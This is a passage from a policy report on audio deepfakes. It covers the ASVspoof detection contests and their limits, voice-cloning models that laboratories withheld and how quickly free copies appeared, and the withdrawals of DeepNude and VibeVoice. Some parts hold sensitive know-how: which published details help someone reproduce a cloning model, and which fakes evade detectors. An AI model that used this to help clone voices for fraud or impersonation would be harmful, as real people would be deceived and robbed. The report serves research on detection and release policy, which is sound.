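For the 2019 contest, speech laboratories spent more than six months helping the organisers build new attacks. In *ASVspoof 2019*, Wang, Yamagishi and colleagues (2019) described 17 attack systems. Their co-authors worked at Google, the Chinese speech company iFlytek, the Japanese companies NTT and HOYA, and several universities. For most systems, they explained why an attacker might choose them, such as for their speed or because free software was available. Teams received examples from six systems, and the other 11 appeared only in the test.

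One of the 11 followed the 2018 design by Jia and colleagues, which copies a voice from a few seconds of speech. Jia and other members of that Google team also co-wrote the 2019 paper. The organisers asked 1,145 people to imagine that they worked in a bank's call centre and to judge recordings from the contest. The listeners rated this system's copies as similar to the target speaker as real recordings were, and almost as human. A year earlier, Jia and colleagues had reported that their generated voices were easy to tell from real ones. The copies also fooled the verifier, which tended to score them as closer to the target than the target's own recordings.

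Another attack differed from this one only in its last step, where it used an older method to turn the spectrogram into sound. Listeners recognised those fakes much more easily. The organisers' two simple detectors had EERs of about 0.1 percent on them, compared with 15 and 19 percent on the fakes made with a neural vocoder. The detectors had evidently relied on a flaw in the older method, which developers were already replacing because it sounded bad.

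Google also gave participants thousands of phrases in 68 synthetic voices. Stanton (2019), in *Advancing research on fake audio detection*, presented this as fulfilling a promise the company had made the year before. She mentioned attacks on voice authentication and forged recordings of public figures, and worried that once people had heard of deepfakes, a liar could more easily dismiss a genuine recording as fake.

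### Scoring the detector and the verifier together

In 2019 the organisers stopped ranking entries by EER and adopted the tandem detection cost function. A bank that uses both a detector and a verifier admits a caller only if the detector accepts the voice as genuine and the verifier accepts it as the customer's. The pair can fail by rejecting a customer, admitting an ordinary impostor or admitting a fake. The measure adds up these failures, weighted by the harm each does and how common the organisers assume such callers to be. The organisers then divide this total by the total for a detector that accepts everyone or one that rejects everyone, whichever is lower. A score of 0 means the pair makes no mistakes, and 1 means the detector is no better than accepting or rejecting everyone.

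One voice conversion method shows why it makes sense to score the detector and the speaker verifier together. The organisers' simple detectors had equal error rates (EERs) of 8 and 20 percent on its fakes, but the fakes raised the verifier's EER only from 2.5 to 3.9 percent. A bank would lose little if its detector missed these fakes, because the verifier would reject most of them.

The contest drew 62 teams. *ASVspoof 2019* (Nautsch, Wang and colleagues, 2021), the paper on the results, reported that the best entry against synthetic and converted speech had a tandem cost of 0.069. Even a perfect detector would have scored 0.063, because the verifier also makes mistakes. That best entry combined seven neural networks and had an EER of 0.22 percent.

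The results on replay were much less reassuring. The best entry had an EER of 0.39 percent on replayed recordings that the organisers had simulated on a computer, but 31 percent on some real ones they had hidden in the test, apparently because the teams had learned to recognise the simulation. One of the organisers' own simple detectors did better on the real recordings than any of the leading entries, with an EER of 13 percent.

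### Telephone lines and crowdsourced voices

The organisers made the 2021 contest more realistic by sending recordings over real telephone connections, including calls from a mobile phone in Spain and internet calls from France to Singapore. The 54 teams received no new training data and had to use the clean recordings from 2019. *ASVspoof 2021* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reports that their detectors performed well on the telephone recordings.

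This was also the first edition with a separate task for deepfakes, in which the speech is meant to fool a human listener and there is no verifier. The organisers compressed recordings in the formats that social media use. The detectors tolerated compression fairly well but did worse when the speech came from a different collection. The organisers' first summary, *ASVspoof 2021* (2021), had called the results "extremely encouraging".

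In 2024, ASVspoof 5 replaced the studio recordings of about 100 people with recordings of almost 2,000 people reading books aloud on their own equipment. The fakes were made with 32 methods. *ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2024) explained that contributors had tested their fakes on stand-in detectors so they could make them harder to catch before the contest began. Some attacks were adversarial, meaning that their makers had altered the sound specifically to mislead a detector or a speaker verification system.

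Fifty-three teams took part. Some used only the contest's data, while others started from large models already trained on huge amounts of ordinary speech. The large models helped a great deal, according to the full analysis by Wang, Delgado and colleagues (2026), also titled *ASVspoof 5*. MaryTTS, which had caused the same trouble in 2015, produced the hardest fakes to detect for teams without large models, but some of the easiest for teams with them. The hardest fakes for teams with large models came from a voice cloning model that anyone could download with a free toolkit. This is worrying because a fraudster is more likely to use a free cloning model than an attack that specialists designed for a contest.

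The organisers also tested whether the detectors would work at a threshold chosen in advance. Calculating the EER requires knowing which recordings are fake, and a bank doesn't know that when a call comes in. At the preset threshold, the entry that best separated fakes from genuine speech classified every recording the same way, so a bank that chose its detector by EER alone could have installed one that accepted or rejected every caller. The team had not been required to adjust its scores, and a simple formula largely fixed the problem.

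ASVspoof has used only English speech. A 2026 contest run by other organisers used more than 100,000 recordings in languages including Mandarin, Japanese and Vietnamese.

### What a 5 percent error rate means in practice

Suppose a bank receives a million calls, 1,000 of them fake, and uses a detector with an EER of 5 percent. The detector catches 950 fakes and misses 50. It also flags 5 percent of the 999,000 genuine calls, or 49,950. Fewer than 2 percent of its 50,900 alarms are correct.

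Even for the winning detector in 2019, which had an equal error rate of 0.22 percent, only about 31 percent of alarms would be correct. King describes false alarms as a fundamental difficulty because every detector will label some genuine speech as fake.

Contest results can hide this problem because so many of the recordings are fake. In the main test set of ASVspoof 5, four in five recordings were fake. If a detector had an EER of 5 percent on that set, almost 99 percent of its alarms would be correct.

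How much false alarms matter depends on what happens after the detector flags a call. A bank could ask every flagged caller an extra security question. That would inconvenience about one caller in twenty and stop most of the fakes, which may be worthwhile. If a phone warned parents about possible fakes, the warnings would be wrong so often that they would soon ignore them.

The detector is more useful where fakes are more common. If the bank ran it only on requests to move large sums, and one such request in twenty was fake, half of the alarms would be right. If a fact-checker received recordings that were as likely to be fake as genuine, 95 percent of the alarms would be right. Both figures assume that the detector still has an EER of 5 percent on recordings from outside the contest.

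### Tests on recordings found online

*Does Audio Deepfake Detection Generalize?* (Müller et al., 2022) reported that researchers had until then evaluated their detectors exclusively on ASVspoof data. Müller and colleagues collected 17.2 hours of audio deepfakes of 58 politicians and celebrities, along with 20.7 hours of genuine speech by the same people. Detectors did far worse on this collection, called In-the-Wild, than their published results had suggested. A later review of the evidence in *Audio Deepfake Detection in the Age of Advanced Text-to-Speech models* (2026) puts the equal error rate above 50 percent, which is worse than chance, for detectors that had been 99 percent accurate on ASVspoof.

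Detectors have improved since then. After ASVspoof 5, its organisers invited the five leading teams that had used outside data to test their detectors on older collections, and four agreed. Wang and colleagues gave each detector 3,000 genuine and 3,000 fake recordings from each collection.

| Test recordings | Lowest EER of the four | Highest EER of the four |
|---|---|---|
| ASVspoof 5 | 3.3% | 4.3% |
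| ASVspoof 2015 | 10.4% | 12.3% |
| ASVspoof 2019, synthetic and converted speech | 16.3% | 26.6% |
| ASVspoof 2021, telephone | 13.1% | 25.6% |
| ASVspoof 2021, deepfakes | 10.6% | 14.9% |
| In-the-Wild | 6.9% | 14.7% |

The detectors did worst on the fakes from 2019, which were older and mostly cruder than those they had trained on. The 2019 winner had an equal error rate of 0.22 percent on the same kind of material. Each contest therefore largely measures how well the teams have learned its data, for the same reasons that face detectors fail on new generators.

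Wang and colleagues trained another detector on seven combinations of ASVspoof data. Better training data helped considerably on In-the-Wild, where the detector's EER ranged from 2 to 12 percent depending on the combination. On another collection, Codecfake, the EER was at least 21 percent with every combination.

The open-source audio detectors that Chandra and colleagues tested also did badly on recordings that circulated in 2024, and speech synthesis has changed since then. *VoxENES 2026* (2026) warns that most test collections rely on speech systems from before 2024 and may make detectors look better than they are. Researchers also still use detectors trained on old data. *Too Emotional to Be Fake?* (October 2026), a test on emotional speech, compared seven detectors that were all trained on the 2019 ASVspoof data. Using the same data makes the comparison fair, but a company that protects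 real callers would want detectors trained on newer data.

Some recent results are much better. *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (2026) reports that a software detector was 94.5 percent accurate at telling genuine speech from fakes made by 138 systems, almost the same as in a smaller test in 2021. Its accuracy fell to about 84 percent on two modern families of speech generator. One of these families, which generates speech piece by piece much as a chatbot does text, now dominates open-source voice software.

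The same study found that people recognised fakes about as well in 2026 as in 2021, with an accuracy of 71 percent compared with 73, but their accuracy on genuine recordings fell from 73 to 64 percent. The comparison is rough because the participants and the fakes were different, but it suggests that people have become more suspicious of everything they hear. Stanton had feared something close to this in 2019. Suspicion helps a cautious bank customer avoid fraud, but it may help a public figure just as much in denying a genuine recording.

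Companies that sell detectors also report good results. *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* (2026), a paper by one such company, cites a leaderboard on which 13 systems scored above 95 percent in October 2026. The company has an obvious interest in the ranking. Even if every figure is right, a detector that misclassifies 5 percent of genuine calls would produce the large number of false alarms in the example above.

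### Whether the contests reduced fraud

ASVspoof's best achievement was persuading people who build speech synthesis to help those who defend against it. Google and other laboratories helped make fake speech for the 2019 challenge, so the teams did not have to guess what a good fake would sound like. The laboratories could help without withholding a paper or closing a product, so they gave up relatively little. Detection researchers were still training their systems on this speech seven years later.

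The arrangement was limited because laboratories chose which systems to contribute and contributed them only once. King considers detecting an entirely new kind of synthetic speech a fundamental problem. ASVspoof can't supply examples quickly enough to solve it, because the contest is held every two or three years and new speech models now appear far more often. Laboratories could instead give detector developers samples from every new model before releasing it. That would give the developers a head start, but only on models from laboratories that cooperate.

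There is much less evidence about fraud than about detectors. ASVspoof entries are scored on prepared recordings, so the results don't measure how much money criminals stole or how many attacks a bank stopped. Some of the research probably reached working systems. Héctor Delgado, one of the organisers, worked at Nuance, which sold speaker verification, and later at Microsoft. Another organiser, Hemlata Tak, works at Pindrop, which sells fraud detection to call centres. But their employment shows only that companies took an interest, and a detector may perform better or worse in use than it did in a contest.

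A bank could measure a detector's effect fairly easily by installing it on randomly chosen telephone lines and comparing confirmed losses and wrongly rejected customers with those on its other lines. It should also count losses through its website and branches, since criminals who fail on the telephone may try something else. Telephone networks could compare complaints from customers with and without a warning service. Election monitors could measure how quickly they identified a fake and how many voters had heard it by then.

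Without such figures, the most plausible benefit is that detectors make it harder to fool a verifier. A criminal who has to get past both the detector and the verifier needs a better fake and more attempts. But he can also avoid the machine and phone a customer's relative, who has no detector. ASVspoof concentrated on attacks against machines until 2021. Many voice scams are aimed at people, and a better detector in a bank's call centre doesn't protect those people unless the bank also notices the payment.

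### VoicePrivacy

Several of the same researchers also run VoicePrivacy, a series of contests in which teams try to hide who is speaking. *The VoicePrivacy 2026 Challenge Evaluation Plan*, by Miao, Tomashenko and colleagues, lists four people who also organised ASVspoof 5, including Yamagishi. The teams' software should change a voice so that neither listeners nor a verifier can identify the speaker, while leaving the words and other qualities of the speech intact.

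Most of these systems use the same techniques as voice conversion, with an invented person as the target. King notes that some instead pick a real person from a database, which makes the result an impersonation. The overlap also complicates detection, because a whistleblower's anonymised recording is synthetic by most technical tests even though the speaker isn't trying to impersonate anyone. Wang and colleagues describe a similar difficulty with new audio compression methods, which can leave traces in genuine speech that resemble those in fakes.

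Anonymising speech could prevent some abuse. If a hospital anonymises its recordings before sharing them, it is much harder for anyone to clone a patient's voice from them. Anonymisation does less for people who have already posted videos of themselves.

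## Voice models that laboratories announced but did not release

A laboratory can try to prevent misuse before detectors are needed by withholding a voice model, which means describing it publicly without releasing the code, the trained weights or a service. Between 2016 and 2024, Adobe, Google, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI announced six systems that could speak in a particular person's voice and kept them from the public, at least at first. Only Meta and OpenAI plainly gave misuse as the reason. Whether withholding the models achieved anything depends on the replication lag, the time until a free system of similar ability appeared, and on what banks, platforms and governments did in the meantime.

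### Adobe's VoCo

In November 2016 Zeyu Jin, a developer at Adobe, demonstrated Project VoCo at the company's annual MAX event. He typed words that the speaker in a clip had not said, and the software added them to the clip in the same voice. According to Creative Bloq's *Adobe prototypes 'Photoshop for audio'*, Jin said the software needed about 20 minutes of recorded speech to do this accurately. Princeton University was a partner in the project. That same month, Kaufman (2016) noted in *Adobe Project VoCo Audio Editor Offers Photoshop-Like Tools* that such a program raised ethical questions about doctored recordings.

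At SIGGRAPH in 2017, the researchers explained that Adobe's software had an ordinary text-to-speech voice say the new word and then converted the result into the speaker's voice. Many people had at first assumed, as fxguide's *What sorcery is this?* did, that Adobe used the 20 minutes of speech to train a neural network, but it didn't.

Adobe showed VoCo as a "sneak", a look at research that might or might not become a product. Many earlier sneaks had ended up in Adobe's software, but VoCo does not appear to have done so. Adobe kept the program to itself but let its researchers publish the idea behind it. The company seems never to have given a safety reason for not releasing VoCo, so it may simply be a prototype that Adobe dropped.

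### Google's speaker transfer and the student who copied it

In June 2018, Jia and colleagues presented a system that could copy a voice from about five seconds of speech. Google published the paper and some audio samples, but did not release the code, the trained networks or the private voice-search recordings used to train the speaker encoder. The paper mentions the danger of impersonation but does not connect it with the decision to withhold the code. Google also had a commercial reason to withhold it, since the Google Assistant and the company's cloud speech service used some of the same underlying models.

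Corentin Jemine, a master's student at the University of Liège in Belgium, rebuilt a voice cloning system that Google had described in a paper but not released. In his thesis, *Real-time Voice Cloning* (2019), he called his program the first public implementation of the method. He defended the thesis in late June 2019, a year after Google's paper appeared.

The paper had made his task much easier. Jia and colleagues had also trained their speaker encoder on public recordings and reported the results. Listeners rated the copied voices' similarity to the originals at 3.03 out of 5 when the encoder was trained on private data, and at 2.54 when it was trained on the best combination of public recordings. A reader therefore knew which public recordings to use and roughly how much worse the copies would be.

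Jemine used that combination. He wrote the speaker encoder himself and adapted other people's open-source code for the synthesiser and the vocoder. His encoder was a smaller network than Google's, and he trained it for one million steps instead of 50 million. Where the paper left something out, he guessed or asked, and he thanked Quan Wang, a Google researcher, for answering his questions. Answering such questions is normal scientific courtesy, but it suggests that Google was not trying very hard to prevent a copy.

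He also built a graphical interface so people could clone voices on ordinary computers "with little data, time and effort". In Ovadya and Whittlestone's terms, the interface moved the method from a data hazard, useful to engineers, towards a product hazard, usable by anyone.

Jemine's copy was rougher than Google's original. His early prototype could imitate most voices but not some uncommon ones, and it produced background noise. He had not finished training the final vocoder when he submitted the thesis, and he lacked the resources for a formal listening test. The one-year lag is therefore how long it took to produce a free system that worked. One that worked as well as Google's probably took longer. According to RepoPilot's *Real Time Voice Cloning*, the program's introduction now says that it "has quickly gotten old" and recommends newer projects.

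### Microsoft's VALL-E and VALL-E 2

In January 2023, *Neural Codec Language Models are Zero-Shot Text to Speech Synthesizers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) presented Microsoft's VALL-E, which needed only three seconds of speech to imitate a voice. VALL-E treats the sample as the start of a sequence and continues it, somewhat as a chatbot continues text. A neural codec, a program that compresses sound for transmission, turns each second of speech into 75 sets of eight code numbers. One network takes the text and the sample's codes and predicts the first number of each new set, one at a time. A second network fills in the other seven numbers, which carry finer detail, and the codec turns the result back into sound.

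When these models continue a recording, they usually reproduce the speaker's tone and the room's acoustics as well as the voice, so an angry speaker still sounds angry and an echo remains. This is useful for repairing a recording, and also for passing off fake speech as part of a real one.

Wang and colleagues measured similarity with speaker verification software, which scores how alike two voice clips are from -1 to 1. Two real recordings of the same person scored 0.754 on average. VALL-E's copies scored 0.580, and those of YourTTS, the best comparable model that anyone could already download, scored 0.337. Human listeners found a smaller gap, rating VALL-E's similarity at 4.38 out of 5 and that of real recordings at 4.5.

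Microsoft published the method behind VALL-E in detail but did not release the trained model. The paper warns that people could misuse VALL-E to fool voice identification or impersonate someone, and suggests that a detector could reduce the risk. It does not say that Microsoft decided to withhold anything. SiliconANGLE (2023) reported a few months later that Microsoft had not released the model because of the potential for misuse.

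In *VALL-E 2*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) described the next version of Microsoft's model. They changed how it chooses codes, because the original sometimes got stuck in a loop, and grouped the codes so that it had fewer steps to predict. They reported "human parity", meaning that VALL-E 2 scored better than real recordings on word errors, naturalness and similarity to the speaker. A copy can score higher than a real recording on similarity because listeners compare both with a short sample of the speaker. The copy reproduces the sample's mood and background noise, while another real recording may differ in either. Chen and colleagues caution that the result applies only to two collections of recordings, both of people reading English aloud.

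Chen and colleagues called VALL-E 2 purely a research project. They wrote that any real-world version should include a way to confirm that the speaker approves and a detector for the speech it generates. In mid-2026, Microsoft still stated on the project's web page, *VALL-E Family*, that it had "no plans to incorporate VALL-E 2 into a product". It used the same wording for a related model, VALL-E R, although it briefly released a different voice model, VibeVoice, in 2025.

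### Meta's Voicebox

Five months after VALL-E, Meta announced Voicebox, a model that needed two seconds of speech to imitate a voice. *Introducing Voicebox* (2023) says the model works in six languages and can also remove noise or replace misspoken words in the middle of a recording, much as VoCo did. The researchers trained it on more than 50,000 hours of public-domain audiobooks to fill gaps in speech, given the surrounding sound and a transcript. Voicebox scored 0.681 for similarity, compared with VALL-E's 0.580, and ran up to 20 times faster.

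Meta released audio samples and a paper but not the model or code, "because of the potential risks of misuse". This reason is more believable than it would have been from most companies, because Meta tended to release its models. The Stack pointed out that the company had released its LLaMA language models to researchers only four months earlier, and that its chief executive had committed himself to open-source AI.

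Meta also described a classifier that could tell Voicebox's output from real speech. Only Meta could run Voicebox, so the classifier would have been valuable mainly if the model had leaked. Meta does not appear to have released Voicebox since.

### OpenAI's Voice Engine

OpenAI previewed Voice Engine in March 2024. The model needed a 15-second sample to copy a voice, longer than VALL-E or Voicebox required, but it was already part of a product with a very large audience. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (2024), it had produced ChatGPT's spoken replies since September 2023 and the six preset voices in OpenAI's service for developers since that November. OpenAI recorded professional actors, with their consent, for the preset voices, but withheld the ability to add custom ones.

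OpenAI's *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (2024) said that generating speech that resembles real people's voices had serious risks, "especially top of mind in an election year". Two months earlier, voters in New Hampshire had received calls that imitated Joe Biden's voice. OpenAI let a few partners use its voice model if they obtained the original speakers' explicit, informed consent and told listeners that the voice was artificial. It also watermarked the audio and monitored use. One partner, a health system in Rhode Island, restored the voice of a young patient who had lost her fluent speech to a brain tumour, using a video she had made for a school project.

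OpenAI described Voice Engine only in outline, saying that the model starts from random noise and gradually turns it into speech. Because the company published no detailed method, Voice Engine was the hardest of the six models to copy from its documentation.

The preview was still limited a year later, according to TechCrunch's *A year later, OpenAI still hasn't released its voice cloning tool* (2025). In December 2025, *Updates for developers building with voice* (Salama, 2025) announced "broader access" to a service called Custom Voices, but only for eligible customers. In 2026, OpenAI still required customers to apply through its sales team and upload a recording of the speaker giving consent. Its guide lists models that can speak in a custom voice, including gpt-realtime-2.1-mini and gpt-live-1, but does not mention Voice Engine.

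### What a paper gives an imitator

Trained weights are the easiest thing for others to use when a laboratory releases its work, because anyone who has them can start cloning voices at once. But a detailed paper supplies much of what others need to train their own model.

In their paper, Wang and colleagues first described VALL-E's architecture, listing the number of layers in its two networks and their size, along with the training settings. These details save an imitator from trying designs that fail. Knowing that a design works is itself valuable, and they also predicted that more data and larger models could almost solve the problem of copying unfamiliar voices.

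The paper also explains how the team prepared the training data. They trained VALL-E on LibriLight, a public collection of 60,000 hours of English audiobooks with about 7,000 speakers. The recordings had no transcripts, so the team produced them with speech recognition software. The codec was already available. Training took 16 graphics processors of a type that went on sale in 2017, which a university or a small company could afford. Chen and colleagues simplified the data preparation further with VALL-E 2, which needs only recordings paired with transcripts.

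VALL-E's published score of 0.580 also gives imitators a target. They can run the same verification software on the same test recordings and see how close their copy comes. Meta didn't need access to VALL-E to show that Voicebox was better, because it could compare Voicebox with the published score.

Anyone trying to reproduce an unreleased model still needs money and time, and has to work out whatever the paper left out. Jemine tried to train his synthesiser on a newer and cleaner collection of recordings that Google's own speech researchers had prepared, but the training failed for reasons he never discovered. Small gaps in knowledge like this can add months of work, and that delay is probably a large part of what withholding the code achieves.

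### How long the copies took

In the table, a free system counts as similar if it can imitate a voice from a short sample without any training on that voice. Chatterbox, which the start-up Resemble AI released in 2025, meets this test. Lags that end with its release are calculated to the end of 2025, so they are upper limits.

| Withheld system | Announced | Speech needed | Free system | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
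| VoCo | November 2016 | 20 minutes | Jemine's program, June 2019 | At most 31 months |
| Google's speaker transfer | June 2018 | 5 seconds | Jemine's program, June 2019 | 12 months |
| VALL-E | January 2023 | 3 seconds | Chatterbox, 2025 | At most 36 months |
| Voicebox | June 2023 | 2 seconds | Chatterbox, 2025 | At most 31 months |
| Voice Engine | March 2024 | 15 seconds | Chatterbox, 2025 | At most 22 months |
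| VALL-E 2 | June 2024 | 3 to 10 seconds | Chatterbox, 2025 | At most 19 months |

Only the second row compares a system with a deliberate copy of it. The true lags in the later rows may be much shorter, because Chatterbox was not the first free model of its kind. *From Qwen3-TTS to Chatterbox*, one user's survey of the options, lists XTTS-v2, a cloning model from a company that shut down in 2024. The lag for Voice Engine could be zero, depending on how good a copy has to be to count.

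Chatterbox is easy to obtain and apparently good. Resemble AI trained it on 500,000 hours of speech, more than eight times as much as VALL-E, and 63.75 percent of listeners in one test preferred it to proprietary models, according to ActuIA. Resemble AI's *Chatterbox Turbo* describes a faster version that needs about five seconds of speech, under a licence that permits almost any use. In the notes to *Chatterbox-TTS* (2025), the company acknowledges Jemine's 2019 student project among the work it drew on.

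The comparison is weakest on quality. Resemble AI had listeners compare the faster version of Chatterbox with commercial systems and VibeVoice on overall preference, naturalness and expressiveness. None of these measures how closely a copy resembles its target, and listeners may well prefer a pleasant voice to an accurate one. The company did not compare Chatterbox with VALL-E 2 or Voicebox, and could not have done so directly without access to them. Researchers could still score Chatterbox on the recordings and software that Wang and colleagues used, which would make the last rows of the table closer to a measurement.

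Voice models also differ in the languages they handle. Voicebox handled six in 2023. The user who wrote the survey wanted French and found that Qwen3-TTS, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, produced an uneven voice and sometimes garbled speech. One person's trouble with one program is weak evidence, but free models that can imitate victims may arrive much later in some languages than in others.

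### The case for withholding

The simplest argument for withholding a model is that a laboratory can release it later but can't recall it once people have downloaded the weights. If nobody yet knows how criminals will use the model, waiting leaves the laboratory free to release it or keep withholding it. The argument holds even when the expected delay is short.

OpenAI argued that previewing Voice Engine without releasing it would give other people time to prepare. It wanted banks to stop using voice to verify customers, governments to consider protecting people's voices, and the public to learn that recordings could be fake. It had shown an early version to policymakers from the summer of 2023, months before it told the public. A preview warns banks about the threat without giving criminals the tool. It also tells criminals that the technology exists, but they would mostly have known that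 by 2024.

OpenAI did not have a version of its voice model that it considered safe for everyone to use. It believed that any wide release should include checks that speakers were knowingly adding their own voices, and should block voices too similar to those of prominent people. Such checks take time to build, and a company can't enforce them once it has released the model's weights.

OpenAI's size made its caution more valuable. A button in ChatGPT would have offered voice cloning to a huge number of people who had never looked for it, including schoolchildren and angry former partners, and a free program on GitHub reaches fewer of them. The time others take to replicate a model shows when the first determined person can obtain the tool, but it is a poor guide to when most people will come across one.

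### The case against

The main objection is that voice cloning was already for sale when OpenAI announced its preview. Fortune (2024) noted that several start-ups sold it and that some of their services were open to the public. ElevenLabs also sold it by then. OpenAI's restraint therefore could not give banks a period without cloned voices. Google's restraint in 2018 might have done so, but it lasted a year, and Google did not ask anyone to prepare.

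Critics can also suspect commercial motives. Companies seldom give away the models behind their products, and warning that a model is dangerous also advertises its quality. OpenAI had taken the same approach with its text generator GPT-2 in 2019. Voice Engine supports the suspicion to some extent, since OpenAI earned money from the model throughout and eventually sold the ability it had held back. Voicebox supports it less, because Meta does not appear to have built a product on it. Even if a company's motives are mixed, withholding a model still keeps it from fraudsters.

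Withholding a model also prevents outside testing. Wang and colleagues wanted to compare VALL-E with AudioLM, a speech model from Google, but could not score AudioLM's speaker similarity because Google had not released it. People who build detectors have the same difficulty, but laboratories can help them without releasing weights, as Google did for ASVspoof in 2019. An independent group could also test a model under supervision on the company's machines.

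Withholding a voice model keeps it from people who would have used it well. Chen and colleagues hoped that VALL-E 2 could help people with aphasia, who have difficulty producing language, or with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, which gradually takes away speech. OpenAI's partner programme shows that a company can serve some of these patients while refusing the general public, though only as many as its partners can reach.

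### Whether anyone used the time

In March 2024 OpenAI said that a wide release of its voice model would need a check on the speaker's consent, and by 2026 it was selling custom voices with such a check. Its developer guide does not mention the other safeguard it had proposed, a list of prominent voices that nobody may copy. The delay seems to have led to a safer product, but this protects people only from misuse of OpenAI's own service.

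OpenAI urged banks in March 2024 to phase out voice-based authentication. Sixteen months later, in July 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, told a conference at the Federal Reserve that some financial institutions still accepted a voiceprint as proof of identity, and that this terrified him. Free voice-cloning software was easy to find at the time. It is unclear from his remark how many institutions had stopped accepting voiceprints by then.

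Governments acted on cloned voices mostly in response to abuse. In February 2024 the US Federal Communications Commission ruled that existing legal limits on artificial voices in robocalls cover AI-generated ones. The ruling came weeks after robocalls faking President Biden's voice and a month before OpenAI publicly previewed its voice model. The private demonstrations to policymakers might have helped officials understand the problem sooner, but this is hard to judge from outside those meetings.

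A researcher could learn more by asking banks when and why they introduced or dropped voice authentication. The dates alone would not be enough, because a bank that dropped it in 2024 could have been reacting to Voice Engine, a commercial cloning service or a theft from one of its own customers. Internal risk assessments would be more informative, especially any that set a deadline because of a laboratory's warning.

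## The withdrawal of DeepNude and VibeVoice

The makers of DeepNude, an app that turned photographs of women into fake nudes, withdrew it in June 2019. Microsoft kept its voice-copying model VALL-E 2 private, but in August 2025 it published VibeVoice, which could also copy voices, and withdrew part of it ten days later. People had already downloaded both DeepNude and VibeVoice, so withdrawing them was harder than keeping a model private.

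### DeepNude

DeepNude's creator, who went by Alberto, told Motherboard (*This horrifying app undresses a photo of any woman*, 2019) that the app was based on pix2pix, an open-source method developed at the University of California, Berkeley. Pix2pix trains a neural network on pairs of pictures to turn one kind into the other, such as an outline of a cat into a realistic cat. The method is so general that a rule about research on faces would not have covered it. DeepNude became abusive through its training on images of women, and it could not undress men.

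According to *The State of Deepfakes* (Ajder, Patrini and colleagues, 2019), a report by the detection company Deeptrace, DeepNude's website opened on 23 June. A free version put a large watermark over each picture, and a $50 version left only a small mark identifying the picture as fake. Each image took 30 seconds, and users needed none of the skill that face-swapping programs required.

Motherboard published its critical article on DeepNude on 27 June. So many people then tried to download the app that its website went offline within 24 hours. By the makers' count, the site had 545,162 visits and 95,464 active users in June, and Ajder and colleagues think most of them came in the day after the article. The visit count doesn't measure downloads, and some visitors were probably just curious. The article was meant to expose the app, but it also publicised it. Without the article, though, the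 makers might have kept selling the app.

DeepNude's makers withdrew the app. "The probability that people will misuse it is too high," they wrote, according to the BBC's *App that can remove women's clothes from images shut down*, though the app had no use other than the one they called misuse. They offered refunds, promised not to release further versions and asked people not to share the app, but copies already installed continued to work. Three weeks later they put DeepNude up for sale for $30,000, and it sold to an anonymous buyer.

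### Copies and successors

The Register's *DeepNude's makers tried to deep-six their pervy AI app* (2019) reported that by 2 July people were trading copies of DeepNude on file-sharing networks and chat servers, including one server with more than 20,000 members. Some copies contained malware. Others no longer marked pictures as fake, and programmers had fixed some of the original's faults. The original app had downloaded its trained model from an online store that was no longer running, but the copies included the model.

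GitHub removed versions of the code in early July. Slashdot's *GitHub Removed Open Source Versions of 'Deepfakes' Porn App DeepNude* (2019) quotes the rule GitHub relied on, a ban on pornographic content; the company adopted its rule on synthetic media only in 2024. GitHub acted on complaints and did not search for copies itself. Quartz noted that some copies still seemed to be available when the Deeptrace report came out. By then two new websites were selling a supposedly improved version, at prices from $1 a photograph to $20 for a month of unlimited use.

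Poynter (2019) retold the story of Rose, a 27-year-old woman in Singapore who had found one of her own photographs on a sex forum, altered to show her naked.

A year later, Sensity's *Automating Image Abuse* (2020), by three of the Deeptrace researchers, described a much larger successor, a free bot on the messaging service Telegram that was simple enough to operate from a phone. Sensity thought an open-source version of DeepNude probably generated the images. By the end of July 2020, users had publicly shared altered pictures of at least 104,852 women, and the number of pictures had grown by 198 percent in three months, according to figures that Fox News reported. The count excludes pictures that users kept to themselves or sent only to people who knew the victim.

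If Sensity was right about the code, DeepNude's release, which lasted less than a week, gave the bot's operators a working program to start from. Withdrawing the app did not stop the abuse. It may have slowed it, since an official app with regular updates might have spread faster than unreliable copies, but nobody has measured whether it did.

DeepNude's direct influence has probably faded. Ding and Suresh still listed it in 2025 among the programs people use to make sexual deepfakes, but *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) attributes the later growth in undressing images to diffusion models, a different technology. Today's undressing services would probably exist even if Alberto had never released DeepNude.

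*From Underground to Mainstream Marketplaces* (Dawoud, Cuevas and Sundara Raman, 2026) describes DeepNude's closure as an early step in several waves of "enforcement and migration". The paper reports 593 offers of AI-generated sexual content on Fiverr, a freelance marketplace. But about three quarters of the sellers joined in 2025, six years after DeepNude closed, so these figures cannot show where its users went.

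### VibeVoice's first ten days

VibeVoice turns a script into a conversation of up to 90 minutes with as many as four voices, which makes it useful for podcasts. Like VALL-E, it turns a sample of each voice into numbers and continues from them. Anyone with a recording of a real person can therefore have a script read in that person's voice. Microsoft's *VibeVoice Technical Report* (2025) warns of "impersonation, fraud, or spreading disinformation".

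Microsoft released VibeVoice on 25 August 2025, according to the project's GitHub page, *VibeVoice* (2025). It released the trained weights of a larger model the next day. On 4 September, Microsoft deleted the larger model from Hugging Face and the code from GitHub. The best evidence for that date is a notice that a user posted the same day with a backup copy of the code, saved about two days earlier.

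On 5 September Microsoft reopened the GitHub page without the code. It said it had discovered people using the tool "in ways inconsistent with the stated intent", but gave no examples. It also said it had disabled the project "until we are confident that out-of-scope use is no longer possible", and this wording was still on the page in December. No company could be confident of that when other people already had the software on their computers. By May 2026 Microsoft said on the GitHub page simply that it had removed the code, but the original promise was still on a separate project website.

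In the documentation file *VibeVoice-TTS*, Microsoft also replaced the installation instructions with the notice "Disabled due to widespread misuse". "Widespread" is a stronger word than anything in the September statement. Microsoft didn't describe the misuse, so outsiders can't tell whether it was reacting to fraud, sexual material or many celebrity jokes, or whether the removal reduced any of it.

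### What Microsoft removed and what it left

Microsoft treated the parts of VibeVoice differently.

| Part | Microsoft's action | Situation in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Text-to-speech code | Deleted on 4 September 2025 | Missing from Microsoft's page, available in copies |
| Smaller model's weights | Apparently left online | Still on Microsoft's Hugging Face page on 23 August |
| Larger model's weights | Deleted on 4 September 2025 | Marked "Disabled" by Microsoft, available in copies |
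| Technical report | Left online | Accepted for a talk at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference |

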